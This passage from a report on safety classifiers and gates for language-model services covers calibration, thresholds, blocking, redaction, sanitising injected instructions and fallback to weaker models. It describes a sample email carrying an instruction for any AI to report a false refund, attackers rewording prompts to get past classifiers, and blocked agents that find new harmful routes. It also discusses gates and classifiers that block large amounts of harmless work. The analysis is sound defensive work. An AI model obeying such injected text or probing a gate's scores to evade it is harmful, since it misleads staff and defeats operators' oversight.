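where *n_b* is the number of decisions in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose that a classifier is 95% confident in half of its decisions and gets 85% of them right, and is 60% confident in the other half and gets 60% right. Its ECE is half of 0.10 plus half of zero, or 0.05.

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the score given to a prompt and *y* is 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. A *p* of 0.97 gives a squared error of 0.0009 for the false administrator's harmful prompt, but 0.94 for the customer's harmless question about a savings account.

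A useless classifier can score well on both measures when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that gives every prompt a score of 0.0001 has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.0001, even though it can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

An average can also hide errors near the threshold. If prompts are grouped into ten equal score ranges, those scoring 0.001 and 0.09 fall into the same group, although a threshold of 0.01 separates them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) therefore adds a count of wrong decisions made with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was one of the best classifiers in that study at telling harmful from harmless text, but it did markedly worse than the study's own model on both confidence measures.

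All six general-purpose models in the main part of Hu's study were overconfident, with an ECE between 0.126 and 0.368. Temperature scaling reduces this overconfidence by dividing the logarithm of each score's odds by a constant, which moves the score towards 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B the best constant was 9, which turns a score of 0.99 into about 0.62. Across the models, temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It doesn't change the ranking of the prompts or any decision at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.01 many decisions would change, because far fewer prompts would have a score that low.

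Even a repaired score is correct only for traffic with the same share of harmful prompts as the test. About half of Hu's items were harmful. Elkan shows how to convert a probability when that share changes. If the test was balanced, the operator multiplies the odds from the test by the odds of harm in live traffic. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If one live prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the new odds are 99 × 1/9,999, which is a probability of about 0.0098. That is just below a threshold of 0.01, so the proxy should release the prompt.

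This conversion assumes that harmful and harmless prompts each look the same as in the test and differ only in how common they are. Attackers who adapt to the gate will break that assumption. Ling and Sheng describe an alternative that needs scores to rank prompts correctly but not to be calibrated. The operator tries many thresholds on labelled examples and keeps the one whose errors do the least total harm. It is hard to find enough harmful examples that resemble those in live traffic.

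### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose that a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that the gate catches 90 of them. The figures are illustrative. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate among the other 999,900 requests:

| False-positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
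| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.38% | 90 | about 3,800 | 2.3% |

Both gates release more than 99.6% of harmless requests, yet most of the requests they block are harmless. One gate wrongly blocks 3,300 more people than the other, although both error rates look negligible.

A gate with a precision of 2.3% can still be worth running. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 99, a service without a gate incurs 9,900 units from its 100 misses. The first gate reduces the total to about 1,490, with 500 from false alarms and 990 from the ten misses, and the second reduces it to about 4,790. But a gate with a false-positive rate of 3.0%, the rate that Park and colleagues measured for PolicyGuard on synthetic prompts, would raise the total to about 31,000 on this traffic, three times the harm with no gate. PolicyGuard may do better in practice, because developers probably paste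 passwords into prompts more often than once in 10,000 requests.

Hu uses the same sum, averaged over all items, to compare moderators. If 5% of items are harmful and both kinds of mistake count equally, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest average loss of the six open models, although it misses 54% of harmful content. Its loss would still be about 0.12 per item, compared with 0.05 for running no moderator, so even the best classifier in a comparison may not be worth using.

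Acceptable precision depends on the response to a flag. At 15% precision, the gate blocks between five and six harmless requests for every harmful one, and the people who sent them have to rephrase or use another model. Most services could accept that, but closing accounts at the same threshold would be much harder to defend.

### Who should set the threshold

The consumer usually knows better than the engine's builder how much harm each kind of error would do it, and several consumers can apply different thresholds to one score. Changing a threshold is also easy. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), which tests a detector for models that process images and text, uses a threshold of 0.4 to keep false refusals low and notes that another deployment can change it without retraining.

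A consumer can't rely on the builder's false-positive rate, because the rate depends on what people send. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) used harmless prompts that contain alarming words to set a linear probe's threshold. At that threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of an attack, while the main model itself refused only 4% of them. Smaller shifts are also common. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds chosen for a 5% false-positive rate on training data gave about 6% on test data.

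There are still good reasons to leave the threshold with the engine's operator. Retraining may change what a score of 0.3 means, so the gate could suddenly behave differently for a customer with a fixed threshold. Exposing scores also helps attackers, who can reword a prompt repeatedly and keep the changes that lower its score.

For harms such as helping someone build a weapon, the model's provider should set the threshold, and customers should be free only to tighten it. The strongest reason is that the public suffers most of the harm if the gate misses such a case, while the company using the model has to deal with every false alarm. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore choose too lenient a threshold. For leaked passwords or off-topic questions, the company bears the consequences of both kinds of error, so it can choose its own threshold, provided that it gets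 a calibrated score and notice of each new version of the engine.

Sometimes the threshold hardly matters. *NEXUS* (2026) checks the plans of AI agents and can allow, revise or block a plan, or ask for confirmation. In a synthetic test, moving its two thresholds changed neither how many unsafe plans it caught nor how many safe ones it stopped, because other signals from rules and the plans' arguments had already determined the outcome.

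### Anthropic's biology classifier

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, and narrowed it two months later. When the classifier fired, a less capable model answered instead. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate people with ordinary questions, but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months.

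Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that its classifier blocks even though they are very likely benign. This is the threshold rule with a very large C_miss, although Anthropic gives no costs or probabilities.

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch and described the permitted uses in detail. It asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms and lab results should now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the other model.

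The 85% reduction counts only fallbacks, so it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the classifier misses. Suppose 1,000 fallbacks fell to 150, and five of the original 1,000 requests were dangerous. The reduction is 85% whether the new classifier catches all five or none. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate for either version. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from a better classifier and how much from a more lenient boundary. Anthropic says the new classifier discriminates more finely, which is plausible given the retraining.

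The announcement also omits the original number of fallbacks and the share of the remaining ones that are harmless. That share depends on how "harmless" is defined. Anthropic intends the classifier to block dual-use work, so by its standard the decision is correct when a vaccine researcher with honest aims loses access to Fable 5, though the researcher would call it a false positive. Anthropic later justifies charging for refusals in biology by saying that false positives there are low in volume, a claim that probably relies on its own definition.

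The boundary can also move toward flagging more requests. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

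## Blocking, flagging and modifying

When a determination counts against a prompt, an answer or a proposed action, the proxy has three basic responses:

- Blocking withholds the item. The model never receives a blocked prompt, and the user never receives a blocked answer.
- Flagging lets the item pass unchanged and leaves a record, such as a log entry or an alert.
- Modifying changes the item and lets only the changed version pass.

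Blocking, flagging and modifying differ in what gets through. If the proxy stops a prompt and also alerts a security officer, this counts as a block, and the alert serves as a record of it. A gate that cuts off a streamed answer halfway blocks only the second half. An operator can add other measures, such as sending a blocked request to a less capable model or barring the sender's account.

### An email with a stray instruction

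Suppose an employee of the bank asks the assistant to summarise an email from a customer. The customer writes that a payment to his landlord hasn't arrived, gives his account number, asks the bank to trace the payment, and wants a reply by Friday. The email also contains an instruction for any AI system that reads it to report that the bank has already agreed to a refund. The employee has done nothing wrong, and the customer may not have either, if he forwarded a message that somebody else had tampered with.

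| Response | What the model receives | What the employee gets |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Nothing | A notice, and an email she has to read herself |
| Flag | The whole email | A summary that may report a false refund |
| Redact the number | The email without the account number | A summary that may still report a false refund |
| Delete the instruction | The email without that sentence | An ordinary summary, perhaps with the account number |
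| Add a notice | The whole email, with a warning not to obey it | An ordinary summary, if the model heeds the warning |
| Rewrite | A new version by another model | A summary as accurate as the rewrite |

The email has two problems, and no single edit in the table fixes both. The bank would probably want to delete the instruction and redact the number.

### What a flag is good for

A flag alone does not stop a false output from reaching the user. In the example, the employee still sees the false refund, just as she would without an analysis engine. An alert beside the summary might make her doubt it, but her own judgement is then the only protection.

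*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) makes a similar point about language models that report the results of a separate solver program. In its setup, a monitor flags a conclusion that contradicts the solver's verdict, while an enforcer replaces the model's conclusion with the one that follows from the verdict. Only the enforcer removes the last failures, and it can do so because a program can compute the right conclusion from the verdict, whereas no program can compute the right summary of an email in that way.

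HiddenLayer describes consumers that only flag a prompt, but none of its patent claims uses flagging alone. Claim 5 adds a flag to the method of claim 1, which already keeps the malicious prompt from reaching the model.

Flags are still useful because they record how the model reacts. If the proxy flags the email instead of blocking it, a reviewer can read the summary to learn whether the model reported the refund, which the bank would never learn from a blocked email. But reviewing flags takes time. The gate with a false-positive rate of 0.38% in the earlier example would produce about 3,890 flags per million requests. At a minute each, reviewers would spend about 65 hours to find 90 harmful requests.

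At least for agents, records from flagging don't reliably predict what will happen once the gate starts blocking. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) ran the same 389 agent tasks with and without a gate. With one of his two gates, 29 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. A blocked agent tries something else, and sometimes it does harm through a new attempt that would not appear in a log of unblocked traffic.

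### Monitors that halt and monitors that edit

Computer scientists worked out what such responses can achieve well before anyone applied them to chatbots. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a policy. The monitor's decision can depend only on the steps so far, not on what the program will do later or might have done instead.

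One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in the "no file read" state and allows every step. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the "file read" state, in which it allows everything except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts the program. A bank could apply the same rule to an assistant that has opened a customer's records.

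Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are policies that forbid some bad event. Any violation of such a policy occurs within a finite number of steps, and no later step can repair it. A halting monitor can't guarantee that anything good happens. It can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but the seller can stop without violating the policy. Similarly, a gate that only blocks can keep a false summary from the employee but can't give her a true one.

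Later theorists gave monitors more powers. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, summarises the resulting edit automata as adding suppression, insertion and transformation. An automaton here is just a set of states with rules for moving between them, like the two-state monitor above. The powers correspond roughly to a gate's responses:

- Truncation ends the sequence before the forbidden step, as when the proxy blocks the rest of an answer.
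- Suppression leaves out a step and lets the sequence continue, as when the proxy redacts an account number or deletes a sentence.
- Insertion adds a step, such as a notice that the email comes from outside the bank.
- Editing combines suppression and insertion, as when the proxy replaces a passage with a rewritten one.

Whether blocking is truncation or suppression depends on what counts as a step. If each word of an answer is a step, stopping the answer is truncation. If each message in a conversation is a step, refusing one message and letting the customer continue is suppression.

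An edit automaton can also hold a step back and release it later. Ray's example is a policy that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton holds the payment until the confirmation arrives, then releases both. A gate that has to decide on each payment at once can't enforce this policy, because the confirmation may never come if it allows the payment, and blocking may stop a payment that would have been confirmed. A proxy that collects a whole answer before releasing any of it uses the automaton's extra power, but makes the user wait.

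Ray shows that a gate which must decide immediately can't enforce any more policies by replacing actions than by only allowing or blocking them. Schneider had similarly found that letting a program choose another step, instead of halting it, added nothing to the set of enforceable policies. Replacing actions does allow more legitimate work to get done, provided that each substitute also obeys the policy. The reason to modify rather than block must therefore be usefulness, since blocking is at least as safe.

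### Soundness and transparency

In the theory, a gate must be sound, meaning that nothing forbidden gets through whatever anyone sends, and transparent, meaning that permitted traffic passes unchanged.

A proxy can be sound by blocking everything or transparent by forwarding everything, so either property is trivial to meet alone. Schneider made the point about blocking in terms of policies. A monitor that enforces a stricter policy than the intended one also enforces the intended one, and the strictest such monitor permits nothing.

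Ray's other gate comes uncomfortably close to that extreme. He ran an agent through 949 test episodes without a gate and again with each of the two gates, which used language models of different sizes as judges:

| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.7% | 25.4% | none |
| Gate with the larger judge | 3.2% | 24.3% | 12% |
| Gate with the smaller judge | 0.4% | 18.0% | 78% |

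The smaller judge stopped most of the attacks largely because it stopped most of what it checked, attacks or not, as Ray says. The larger judge's reduction in attacks was not statistically significant.

Both requirements can hold exactly when the gate checks discrete actions against a written rule. Ray imagines an assistant that must not transfer more than a set amount to any recipient in a day. A program can add up the transfers and block any that would exceed the limit while allowing the others. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves soundness for a system of this type. If an agent's actions so far comply with the specification, any tool call the system returns will keep them compliant. If the system can't find such a call within a fixed number of attempts, it returns an error.

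Ray also has a rule that the assistant must never email personal information to an unapproved recipient. A program can check the list of recipients, but deciding whether the text contains personal information requires a judge that can make mistakes. Soundness therefore holds only relative to the judge's verdicts.

Schneider noticed a similar gap in ordinary software. His rule about files and messages works only if the monitor recognises every way the program can send a message, including any that are buried deep in the program. There are far more ways to say the same thing in language than there are for a program to send a message.

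Frost shows what a guard can guarantee when its policy ignores meaning. His guard checks streamed text against pairs of patterns and withholds the chunk that would complete a pair. If the patterns are the whole words "color" and "shape", the guard releases "color", records it, and withholds a later chunk containing "shape". Frost proves that the guard withholds the same chunk as a full rescan of the text would, however the stream is divided, and about 202,000 test cases produced no mismatch. But text that uses "hue" and "form" instead gets through. The guard also blocks at "shape" even if the next letter would have made it "shapes", which the policy allows. Frost describes the result as conformance to a policy, not as evidence of semantic safety.

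Transparency is hard to apply to text. Ray's strict version forbids any change to permitted traffic, so a gate that adds a notice to every email violates it. A looser version might allow changes that preserve meaning, but someone would then have to define when two texts mean the same thing. Schneider pointed out that mechanisms that modify a program before it runs also need a definition of "equivalent". Programmers can often supply one, but nobody has a test for whether two versions of a complaint are equivalent for every purpose.

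Deletion can also make a harmless text harmful. In Schneider's theory, halting early never turns a permitted sequence into a forbidden one, but that guarantee does not cover removing words from the middle of a text. If a filter removes the second half of "pay the landlord, but only after I have phoned you", the customer's conditional instruction becomes an unconditional one.

### The case for modifying, premise by premise

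Blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, even when enforcement intercepted up to 94% of individually unsafe actions. The survey doesn't show that modifying those actions would have worked better.

The argument for modifying the customer's email has three premises:

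1. The gate can separate the harmful part from the rest.
2. The rest keeps the meaning that the task needs.
3. The gate checks the changed version before using it.

If all three hold, the employee gets a sound summary where a block would have given her none.

The account number is easy to separate from the surrounding text because it has a fixed form, but the stray instruction is harder to separate because both it and the text around it are ordinary prose. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that a prompt has no clear separation between instruction and data, and they contrast this with older web security, where a filter can remove or encode dangerous characters by rule.

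One method for removing injected instructions tells a separate language model to follow any instructions in the text and produce a single token. It then uses the model's attention weights to measure which words most influenced that token, and removes them. The better an injected instruction is at commanding a model, the more it stands out. In the reported tests, this brought the success rate of attacks close to zero, and cleaning a text of several thousand tokens took about 1.8 seconds.

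*SPILLWAY* (2026) uses rules, without calling a model, to replace suspect passages with an inert placeholder. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) compares sentences, removes those it classifies as injected, and rejoins the rest in their original order.

None of this helps when the whole request is harmful. The false administrator's request for a list of account holders, for example, contained nothing worth keeping. HiddenLayer also describes attacks that split a harmful request into several pieces with harmless text in between. Each piece may look innocent, so a filter that searches for the harmful part may not find one.

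The premise about meaning is the weakest. Geng and colleagues assume that the text to be processed is data and generally contains no instructions, but a customer's email contains many. "Please trace the payment" is an instruction, and it is also the main thing a summary of the email should report. A tool that looks for whatever makes a model obey may well remove it.

The danger is plainer in *VIGIL* (2026), whose sanitiser deletes any whole sentence that contains a command, a recommendation or a word such as "should" or "please". VIGIL uses it on descriptions of software tools, where little is lost because the documentation of parameters survives. Applied to the bank's email, the same rule would remove the request to trace the payment and might leave little except the greeting.

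One SPILLWAY rule would be a particular problem for banks because it removes any claim that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account details. The rule exists because fraudsters constantly make this claim, but honest customers also make it, for example when their landlord changes banks. A placeholder at least lets the employee see that something is missing and open the original.

Whether the remaining text is good enough depends on the task. The sanitiser in *CausalArmor* (2026) is given the user's request and keeps only the facts relevant to it, while the sanitiser in *AgentSys* (2026) receives neither the request nor the user's intent. Having the request should help a sanitiser keep the right sentences. But if the employee had asked whether the email was an attempt at fraud, the stray instruction would be the most relevant sentence in it, and deleting it would remove the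 evidence.

HiddenLayer's patent makes a second check optional. After the proxy modifies a prompt and the model processes it, the answer can go straight to the user, or the analysis engine can examine it first. The patent doesn't describe running the classifier again on the modified prompt, which would take the least compute to catch a failed deletion.

Soft Instruction Control, a defence that *No More, No Less* (2026) describes, uses a model to rewrite a text without its instructions, then blocks the run if either of two checks fails. For the first check, the software adds a harmless instruction about cleaning windows before the rewrite. If that instruction survives, the rewrite has failed and the run stops. Otherwise a second model inspects the rewritten text, and the run stops if it finds a problem. AgentSys cleans the text only after a check has refused an action that the agent proposed,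 then restarts that part of the task, up to a fixed number of times.

A second check adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the rewriter leaves the instruction in 5% of tampered emails and the detector misses 10% of such instructions overall. If the failures are unrelated, 0.5% of the tampered emails get through, but if the detector misses every instruction the rewriter leaves in, 5% do. An attacker will look for instructions that fool both, so the bank should use a detector that works differently from the rewriter.

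The argument for modifying is therefore good for the account number but only moderately good for the instruction. It does not apply to irreversible actions.

### Redacting personal data

Redaction replaces a piece of data with a marker. It is the most established form of modification, and FINOS recommends filtering or anonymising private information in prompts, especially when an outside company hosts the model. For the email, it could work like this:

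1. The proxy finds the account number and replaces it with "ACCOUNT-1".
2. It stores the pair in a table that the model cannot read.
3. The model writes a summary that mentions ACCOUNT-1.
4. The proxy puts the number back before the employee reads the summary, if she has the right to see it.

A numbered marker is better than a blank because, if the email mentions both the customer's account and the landlord's, the model can still identify which one the money came from.

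FINOS warns that systems must put the real number back securely. The proxy has to check who will receive the text before it does this. Otherwise, if a stray instruction gets the model to write ACCOUNT-1 in a message to a stranger, the proxy will fill in the real number.

According to FINOS, fixed patterns work well for things like email addresses and less well for private information in general. A pattern that looks for eight digits in a row will find most British account numbers, but it will also remove a date written as 20260503 and miss an account number typed with a space in the middle. Fixed patterns will also miss descriptions such as "the only vet in our village", which may identify a person as surely as a name.

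Streaming makes answers even harder to redact. If the model sends an account number in two chunks, a guard like Frost's can withhold the chunk that completes it, but the digits in the first chunk are already on the screen. That may be tolerable for an account number but is much less so for a password. To redact the whole item, the proxy has to hold back any text that could be the start of a sensitive item until enough text has arrived to determine whether it is.

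### Matching the response to the type and severity

The responses in HiddenLayer's patent include blocking, modifying, alerting administrators and recording how the system behaved during a suspicious prompt. The response depends on the type or severity of the attack, but the patent doesn't specify which response suits which attack.

The costs from the threshold rule help to fill that gap. Let blocking a harmless email cost 1 and passing a harmful one cost 99, as before. Suppose also that deletion fails on 5% of harmful emails, and that altering a harmless email costs 0.2 because the summary may lose something. If *p* is the probability that an email is harmful, the expected costs are:

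- 99*p* for passing it, with or without a flag.
- 0.05 × 99*p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*) for modifying it.
- 1 − *p* for blocking it.

Modifying has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 0.002 and 0.14. Below that range the proxy should let the email pass, and above it the proxy should block. If deletion failed half the time, the upper limit would drop to about 0.016, and modifying would hardly be worthwhile. The invented figures also assign no loss to blocking a harmful email. In the example, blocking would also stop the customer's honest request, which is in the same message, and that is a reason to modify at higher values of *p* as well.

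The type of problem affects these numbers more than the score does. Redaction rarely fails on a well-formed account number, so the proxy can redact at almost any level of suspicion. Deleting the problem text from a request to list other people's accounts would leave nothing useful, so the proxy can only pass or block the request. Rude language does little harm if it gets through, so a flag may be enough.

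Tailoring responses to the attack type also introduces a new source of error, because the engine can detect an attack but misclassify it. If it classifies an encrypted request as one that merely contains odd characters, the proxy may strip a few symbols and forward the rest. When the engine has high confidence that a prompt is malicious but low confidence about the type, the proxy should use the strictest of the responses assigned to the likely types.

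## Switching to a less capable model, and whether to tell the user

Blocking a prompt leaves an honest user with no answer, and modifying it works only when the gate can separate the dangerous part from the rest. Suppose a security engineer at a bank asks Claude Fable 5 to write a working exploit for a flaw in the bank's own login page so that she can test the repair. The whole request is for attack code, so removing the dangerous part would leave nothing to answer. The gate can instead send the prompt unchanged to a less capable model. The engineer then gets an answer, but without the stronger model's skill at writing exploits.

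### When a weaker model is a safe substitute

Rerouting works when only the stronger model can do the harmful task. If customers can also use the weaker model directly, its answer gives an attacker nothing they couldn't already get.

Anthropic sets its fallbacks separately for each model and topic. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describe these fallbacks as of October 2026:

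| Requested model | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Building frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

Opus 5 can take over biology questions from Fable 5 because Anthropic considers it less capable at the long research projects that could lead to serious risk. It is not a substitute for Fable 5 in cybersecurity, where Opus 5's own classifiers send the riskier requests to Opus 4.8.

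Rerouting doesn't help against someone posing as the bank's administrator. A weaker model with access to the same records can list account holders just as well, and it may be easier to fool. Rerouting also doesn't help when someone tries to extract a model's internal reasoning. Anthropic recommends no fallback for those requests and tells developers to change the prompt.

For a leaked password or account number, the important difference between two models is where they run. *ComplianceGate* (Dey, 2026) describes a router for financial companies that sends prompts containing personal data to models on local servers. If its classifier is less than 80% confident, the prompt goes to the most capable local model. Anthropic's fallback instead sends doubtful requests to a weaker model, because it is meant to limit what the model can do. Dey reports 99.2% accuracy for the classifier, but it reads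 only the first 128 tokens of a prompt, so it would miss an account number at the end of a long email.

A good substitute also lets the gate be more cautious. With a loss of 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a miss, the threshold rule gave a blocking threshold of 0.01. If an honest user loses 0.2 by getting the weaker model's answer, and the weaker model can't do any of the harm, the threshold for rerouting is 0.2 / (0.2 + 99), or about 0.002. The gate can then reroute prompts that are a fifth as likely to be harmful as those it would block. If the weaker model could do half the harm, blocking would be better than rerouting for any prompt whose probability of being harmful is above about 0.016.

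This may explain why Anthropic could release Fable 5 with such broad classifiers. The fallback covered every cybersecurity topic as well as biology, according to Anthropic's launch-day guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026).

### Claude Fable 5's fallback, step by step

In Anthropic's apps, switching is on by default. Developers who use the API have to ask for it in each request. They can name up to three fallback models or choose the "default" setting, which lets Anthropic pick a model according to the category of the refusal. If the engineer's request goes through the API with the default setting, this is what happens:

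1. Fable 5's classifiers check the request, and the cybersecurity classifier declines it.
2. The API selects a permitted fallback model, which for this example is Opus 4.8, and runs the same request on it.
3. Opus 4.8 answers, unless its own safeguards also decline. If every model in the chain declines, the caller gets the last refusal.
4. The response names Opus 4.8 as the model that answered. A marker records the switch and the category that caused it, and the usage record lists both attempts.

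In the apps, the engineer sees a notice of the switch and a label on the answer naming the model. She can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation and lets her decide what to do. That setting suits users who prefer no answer to a weaker one.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. The engineer's harmless question about an attached malware report could therefore cause a switch.

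If Fable 5's classifiers decline a request before any output, the user sees only the fallback model's answer. The first words take longer to appear because the delay includes the failed attempt.

When a decline comes halfway through a streamed answer, the text already on the screen stays there and the fallback model continues from it. The API passes on that text but not Fable 5's reasoning or any unfinished tool calls. The user gets a continuous answer, but the protection is weaker. If Fable 5 has already written the difficult part of an exploit, the user keeps it and Opus 4.8 can build on it.

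Without streaming, the API discards the partial answer and the fallback model starts from scratch. This is safer for dangerous topics because nothing the stronger model wrote reaches the user or the weaker model.

For about an hour after a switch, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model. This avoids a wasted attempt, because the flagged text is still part of the conversation and Fable 5's classifiers would probably decline again. To do this, the API stores the name of the model that answered and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the conversation so far, but not the messages themselves.

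The drawback is that the engineer's next question will also go to Opus 4.8, even if it is only about the wording of her report. That response has no switch marker, because no model declined the question, so a program has to check the model's name or the usage record to find out which model answered. The program must also handle the API trying Fable 5 again at any time, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the memory will work. In the apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.

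If the fallback model is overloaded or the caller has reached its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal and a suggested model to try directly. It doesn't send the request back to Fable 5, so the system fails closed.

A company that uses a fallback model needs enough capacity on both models. If it sends 100,000 requests an hour and Fable 5's classifiers decline 2% of them, it needs capacity for 2,000 requests an hour on the fallback model, plus the later turns of those conversations. It may not notice a shortage, because refusals arrive with a success status. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to raise an alarm when the gap between them grows.

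Agents need extra care because the setting does not carry over to model calls that a tool makes. Bricken and colleagues explain that when several agents work on one job, only the agent that received the refusal moves to the fallback model. The finished work may then combine output from two models, and the reader might not know which parts came from which model.

Anthropic has changed these rules several times since launch. In June 2026, developers had to name the fallback model themselves, Opus 4.8 was the only one available, and the hour-long memory didn't apply to streamed requests. *Fallbacks*, documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, still lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5 through the API, although the apps use Opus 5 for biology. Programs can request the current list from Anthropic, which is safer than relying on a copy.

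### OpenAI's routing since February 2026

OpenAI tried rerouting four months before Anthropic launched Fable 5. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its risk framework. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cybersecurity work.

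OpenAI mostly applied its checks to accounts, so a flagged customer could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex until they verified their identity through a trusted-access programme. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests in most cases instead. A single request can trigger Anthropic's fallback, and a new conversation can start on the stronger model again.

OpenAI started rerouting requests when not all of its products could display a notice to users. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying customer reported that the model suddenly became slower and felt different on 12 February. He turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted OpenAI as saying it planned to add notices to its coding products. By the time of *Cyber Safety*, a test version of one product had them, and OpenAI expected the rest to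 follow within days.

The logs showed which model answered, so OpenAI wasn't hiding the switch from anyone who knew to check them. But most users have no reason to read logs, and this user did so only because the service had slowed down.

Dey's router adds only about 7 milliseconds to a request, but the user may notice a much longer delay because the substitute model can itself be slower. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's blog post from April, lists slower responses among the effects of OpenAI's rerouting. He writes that the rerouting covered GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 too, and that OpenAI flagged a user who was reorganising the interface code of his own program. Reports like this show that mistakes happened but don't give a false-positive rate.

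With GPT-5.6, OpenAI let users decide whether to switch to a less capable model. The two stronger versions, Sol and Terra, could pause for an extra safety check. During the wait, the user could retry the same request on Luna, which was faster but less capable. OpenAI promised that its coding product would not "silently switch models through this control". After repeated suspicious requests, the extra checks could temporarily apply to everything an account sent to Sol or Terra, including questions unrelated to security or biology.

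According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the retry option exists because OpenAI expected Sol's cybersecurity safeguards, which blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, to inconvenience honest users. But OpenAI also rated Luna, the substitute, "High" for cybersecurity, so it was not clearly below the level at which OpenAI requires extra safeguards. Rerouting becomes harder to justify as the cheaper models improve.

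OpenAI's newer *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, which covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API, describes a check followed by either the answer or no content, and no longer includes the retry on Luna. For models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI applies "standard refusals" unless an approved customer has turned on trusted access for the request. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra may slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity.

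According to its safety documentation, OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This partly reproduces the effect of rerouting, since some users get less help than others from the same product. But Astra still writes the answer, so a log that records only the model's name wouldn't show the difference.

### What a refusal costs the sender

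In June 2026, Anthropic didn't charge for requests refused before any output, or count them against the caller's rate limits. That was fair to people whom the classifier stopped by mistake, but it also helped attackers, who could send 100,000 rewordings of a forbidden request and pay only for those that got past the classifier.

By the autumn, Anthropic counted every refusal against the rate limits and charged for early refusals in three categories, including biology. If each reworded prompt in those categories has 400 tokens, Anthropic would now charge for up to 40 million input tokens at Fable 5's prices for the same attempt, and the rate limits would slow it down.

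Early refusals for cybersecurity are still free, and Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 to expect high fallback rates in security work. Charging for these refusals would probably make many honest programmers pay for the classifier's mistakes. The exemption also lets attackers keep probing the cybersecurity classifier for free, up to the rate limit.

Anthropic justifies the charges by citing low volumes of false positives in its developer documentation and low rates in its help pages. These claims are easy to confuse. If a classifier stops ten requests a day and eight are harmless, the volume of false positives is low but most of the blocks are wrong. Customers who pay for refusals would need the rate to judge whether the charge is fair.

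When a request falls back, the sender also pays for the fallback model's answer, on top of any charge for the declined request. In the cybersecurity example, the engineer's company pays only for Opus 4.8 if the decline comes before any output. A biologist whose request is declined at the same point pays for Fable 5 to process the prompt and for Opus 5 to answer it. If the decline comes partway through an answer, the charge for the declined request covers the input and the text already produced, whatever the category.

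Anthropic refunds one cost of switching. The service can cache its processing of the earlier conversation to save computation, but the fallback model can't use the other model's cache. Bricken and colleagues explain that storing text in a new cache costs at least 1.25 times the normal input price, while reading from an existing one costs a tenth of it. Anthropic charges the reading price for a fallback, so moving a 50,000-token conversation costs the same as 5,000 ordinary input tokens instead of at least 62,500.

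### The case for hiding the switch

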